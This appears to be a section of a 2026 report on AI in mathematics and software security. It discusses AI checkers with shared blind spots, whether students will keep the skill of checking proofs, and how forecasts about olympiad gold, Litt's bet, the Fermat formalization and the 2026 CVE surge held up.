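Companies could also use another AI as the checker. If it caught 90% of the errors in Anthropic's findings, the error rate would fall from 5.8% to about 0.6%. If it had the same blind spots as the first model and caught only 40%, the rate would still be 3.5%. Catalini and colleagues think such shared mistakes will make AI checking dangerous because companies will feel safer than they are. They assume a large penalty for shared mistakes in their model but don't estimate it. To measure how often mistakes are shared, companies can plant known errors and count how many both models miss.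 They can also use a different kind of checker, such as a program that tries to reproduce a crash.

### Will people still know how to check?

All these calculations take the supply of human checkers as given. That supply might shrink if AI produces most results, because people may learn to judge results by producing their own. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) considers this possibility for university mathematics. In the hopeful scenario, students leave routine work to AI and concentrate on choosing problems, judging arguments and finding errors. In the pessimistic scenario, they never develop those skills, because someone who has never constructed a proof can't reliably criticize one.

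How much slow checking limits the gains depends on the type of check. A student can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, without knowing how to solve the equation. Finding the gap in a long proof takes skills closer to those needed to write the proof. To show how different the skills can be, Osano cites the well-known difficulty that many students can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it to decide whether a particular function has one.

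Optimists usually point to calculators. Teachers feared that calculators would ruin children's understanding of arithmetic, but they mostly didn't. Osano points out that students had normally learned the basics first, and that a calculator could do only a small part of mathematics. Students still had to practise choosing a method and writing a proof because a calculator couldn't do either. AI can attempt all of mathematics, and its wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones. The calculator therefore isn't a reliable precedent, although Osano doesn't take this as proof that skills will decline.

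Catalini and colleagues describe the same danger with a formula for how expertise changes over time:

growth in expertise = δ × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × expertise

Here δ is how quickly people learn, γ is the importance of study relative to practice, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. Practice can be real work or a simulation, though a poor simulation counts for less. If practice stops, the first term is zero however much people study. With d at 5% a year, for example, half the expertise would then be lost in about 14 years. A shortage of checkers could therefore take a long time to become obvious, because people who trained before AI would still be working.

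The formula multiplies study by practice, so study adds nothing without practice. If study could partly replace practice, expertise would decline more slowly and might settle at a lower level. The evidence that Catalini and colleagues cite is indirect. One paper found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, mainly where AI replaced tasks instead of helping people do them. This suggests that fewer people are getting early experience in those jobs, but the paper didn't measure whether anyone has become worse at spotting mistakes.

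Mathematics may be better protected than most professions. Students already spend years proving theorems that others proved long ago, and nobody pays them for the results. Universities can continue this even if AI proves every new theorem. Osano recommends that students learn to construct a type of argument before they delegate it, and that they delegate only as much as they can check themselves. Security has a less established training path, and AI is taking over some of the bug-hunting that newcomers used to learn from.

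AI could make it easier for students to practice checking, since a model can produce any number of flawed proofs or insecure programs for them to examine. Experts who check AI's work also create data that developers can use to train automatic checkers, as DeepSeek did with its graded proofs. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse", because the experts are helping to make themselves replaceable. It hurts the experts' future wages but increases the amount of checking available. Losing some human skill is acceptable if automatic checkers improve faster than human checkers decline, and if somebody can still tell when the automatic ones fail.

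Osano leaves open whether people have to construct mathematics before they can verify it, or whether this only seems necessary because of how universities have taught it. To help settle the question, researchers could teach two similar groups of students the same material, let only one group use AI to write proofs, and then ask both to find planted errors without help. If the AI group did as well on long, unfamiliar proofs, the loss of checking skill would be a much smaller worry.

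## How well have forecasts held up, and what do they say now?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and security. Their record on practical effects is more mixed. They overestimated how quickly public concern about AI would grow, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and the number of published software flaws. Few made dated forecasts about checking results. Kevin Buzzard's plan to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to one, and AI beat its schedule by years.

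### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their estimates. The same year, a forecasting tournament put a similar question to specialists and to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what eventually happened:

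| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Over 16% |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Christiano | Under 8% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% |

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025.

One surprise doesn't prove that an 8% forecast was unreasonable, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. Christiano suggested in advance that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own should double, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability (16%/8%). If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative credibility should rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (92%/84%). He added that it would be reasonable to adjust their credibility by less than this, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

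The tournament gives better evidence because it also covered three other AI tests. Specialists gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The four mistakes aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all of them.

### Litt's bet on research papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by March 2030 AI would not be writing number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals. The AI had to work without mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper (Besiroglu, 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*). Litt, who would judge the result, risked $750 to win $250, a fair bet for somebody who thinks AI has a 25% chance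 of succeeding.

Less than a year later, Litt wrote that he expected to lose the bet, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI released its ten results. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* quotes him as saying that the event "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certainly important enough for the *Annals*, but it doesn't meet the bet's condition that the AI work alone, because Alpöge guided the approach.

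Litt has explained why his forecast was wrong. He correctly saw that models lacked many skills mathematicians use, but he assumed they would need those skills to do excellent work. Some of the skills were easier for models to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' enormous knowledge could make up for their absence. He had also imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he says is definitely not true.

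Outside forecasters also can't see the models that companies have not released. Before the first batch of First Proof problems, Litt expected public models to solve two or three. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that public models solved two in the organizers' own tests, and that amateurs and mathematicians who linked several models together solved one more. Litt's forecast was therefore about right for public models, but OpenAI's internal model appeared to solve five problems and Google DeepMind's system appeared to solve six.

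### Five years of work in 11 days

Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024 with a five-year grant of £1 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*. Claude's successful run took 11 days. Anthropic started the attempt early in August, and the first runs failed when the agents lost track of the project, so the whole effort took about a month.

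The comparison is inexact because Buzzard also promised to add the underlying number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide for exploring the modern proof, and Claude did neither. But Claude's work may well have cost less. The Next Web calculates that the six billion tokens the agents wrote would cost $300,000 at the public price of a similar model, not counting staff or the text the agents read.

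A 2024 prediction that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would take until 2029 would have been badly wrong about writing the code, but Buzzard's original schedule may still be realistic for getting it into Mathlib, the library that other mathematicians use. Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and in September it had more than 600 contributions waiting for a human reviewer.

### The flood of CVEs

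The 2025 forecast from FIRST, the association of security response teams, was off by only 7.48%, according to SecurityBrief UK. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that in February FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was 59,427 CVEs, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673. FIRST also called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible", according to Computer Weekly (2026).

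The CVE count was already high by early May, and *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) revised the forecast total to 65,632. FIRST's June forecast was close to 66,000. But the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The revised forecast failed because the pace more than doubled after April. Gamblin's figures imply about 20,300 CVEs in the first four months, or 169 a day. Reaching 66,000 would have required about 187 a day for the rest of the year, but the actual rate from May to mid-November was about 400.

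If that rate continues, VulnCheck will have counted roughly 120,000 CVEs by the end of the year, just above the upper limit of FIRST's February forecast. The website CVE.ICU's count is a little lower and would end just below that limit. FIRST's wide February range has therefore been more useful than its updated single number, which mostly extrapolated from the spring's pace.

Anyone tracking AI-assisted vulnerability discovery could also easily have focused too much on Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing got much of the attention. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of this year's CVEs to AI-assisted searching, but VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of them. Many other researchers and companies made the rest of the AI-assisted findings.

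FIRST was also too optimistic about the workload for teams that patch live systems. In June it expected the load to stay steady, according to Help Net Security, but additions to the US catalogue of exploited flaws were up 37% by the end of September.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters expected more than they got. The organization AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

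| Measure | When they answered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

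Forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of about three and slightly overestimated how well AI would fix software bugs. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, partly because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open.

This group was unusually confident about AI and still predicted only about half the actual revenue, which is evidence against the view that technologists always overestimate how fast people will adopt AI. Revenue shows that customers were willing to pay, but not how much useful work they got done.

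The 2022 tournament has a clearer example of practical effects that came more slowly than forecast. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These technologies need factories and equipment, so they are weak evidence about checking proofs and somewhat better evidence about replacing old machines that can't run a security update.

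Overall, forecasters made more mistakes about capability, and most of those were underestimates. This is partly because they made more forecasts about capability, which a medal or a test score can settle quickly. There is no similar public result when maintainers finish reading their reports.

How well forecasts about checking have held up depends on the kind of work. Formalization progressed much faster than Buzzard's plan allowed for, while warnings about proofs in ordinary prose have held up better. In March, Howlett's article suggested that subtly wrong AI proofs might soon overwhelm the people who check them, and Litt complained that the profession wasn't adapting. Seven months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, more than half of them without a Lean proof of the main result.

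### What people expect now

OpenAI's most specific target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company said in September 2026 that it had met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern". The 2028 target isn't a neutral forecast, because OpenAI set it for its own product, but the company has internal results that outsiders lack.

*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* considers a future in which, for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs. Hilton, a researcher, thinks this is plausible even if AI doesn't speed up AI research. If OpenAI reaches its target, AI will probably speed up that research, and the gap between mathematics and office work could be shorter.

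Litt now expects rapid progress to continue for at least another year. In *A beginning for mathematics*, written in September, Litt (2026) starts from the premise that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He therefore advises universities not to build careers around skills that models still lack, such as developing theories, because models improve faster than universities change. He is hopeful about the outcome if the profession adapts, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also said human expertise in mathematics could disappear.

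He made that remark around the time of an August meeting at OpenAI's offices, where leading mathematicians discussed what superhuman AI would leave for people to do. The organizers had asked them to assume there would be such AI, so the meeting isn't evidence that they all expect it. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes the gloomy scenario he presented there, which he said was not a prediction.

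In the scenario, AI makes formalizing proofs cheap and effective in 2028. The effective part came true within a month, when AI formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The cost depends on the theorem. The Fermat run would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but The Next Web reports that three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions formalized another famous result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days.

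Litt also doubts that people will always have to check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem, because he sees no reason why models won't learn to do it well. They don't yet, but their progress on proofs makes his view more plausible than it would have been a year ago.

Others expect formalization to become routine but don't say when. Buzzard predicted in September that people would start formalizing new research "on the fly", and the Riemann hypothesis arrived as Lean code 11 weeks later. On 11 November, Quanta Magazine said that all mathematical knowledge will eventually be formalized. Axiom had just formalized the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry, and the Weil conjectures, which are central to modern number theory. But nobody seems to have published a well-supported date by which most of the existing literature will be formalized. Anyone who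 gives one should specify whether the code only has to exist or also has to pass Mathlib's human reviewers.

Security experts disagree even about the next few months. Researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge of newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to Hinton, and Linus Torvalds already sees signs of a peak in Linux. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, reportedly warned in mid-November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was only a few months away and that there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure (Hendrix and Faler). Both views could be right if volunteer-run projects run out of old bugs before power companies finish installing the fixes.

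Lojo (2026), in *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, predicts that software flaws could be found faster than they are patched in 2027. This is already true of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports. FIRST's median forecasts from February, 51,018 new CVEs in 2027 and 53,289 in 2028, now look far too low. They could be right only if the number of new CVEs fell by more than half.

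### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Extending a trend is often a good way to forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the trend. But extending a trend works only while a test still has tasks that the best models fail.

The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% in a year, a factor of 2.3. Another year of the same growth would give an impossible 192%. A forecaster can avoid this by extrapolating the odds of success, which rose about 8.5-fold. Another such rise would give a score of 97.5%. At that level, a few faulty questions can matter more than any difference between models. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified's questions contain errors, and found that some forecasts for another test exceeded its theoretical maximum.

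Time horizons have no maximum, but researchers can measure them only with the tasks they have. AISI's longest security task takes an expert 12 hours. A year-long project takes about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 more doublings. At AISI's recent rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, models would reach that length in about three years. At its earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, they would take about five. AISI has no tasks long enough to test whether the trend continues beyond 12 hours.

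OpenAI's target for 2028 has the same difficulty. In October its agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, they would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. But a six-month research project is more than 100 times as long as those tasks, and choosing the right project is part of a researcher's job.
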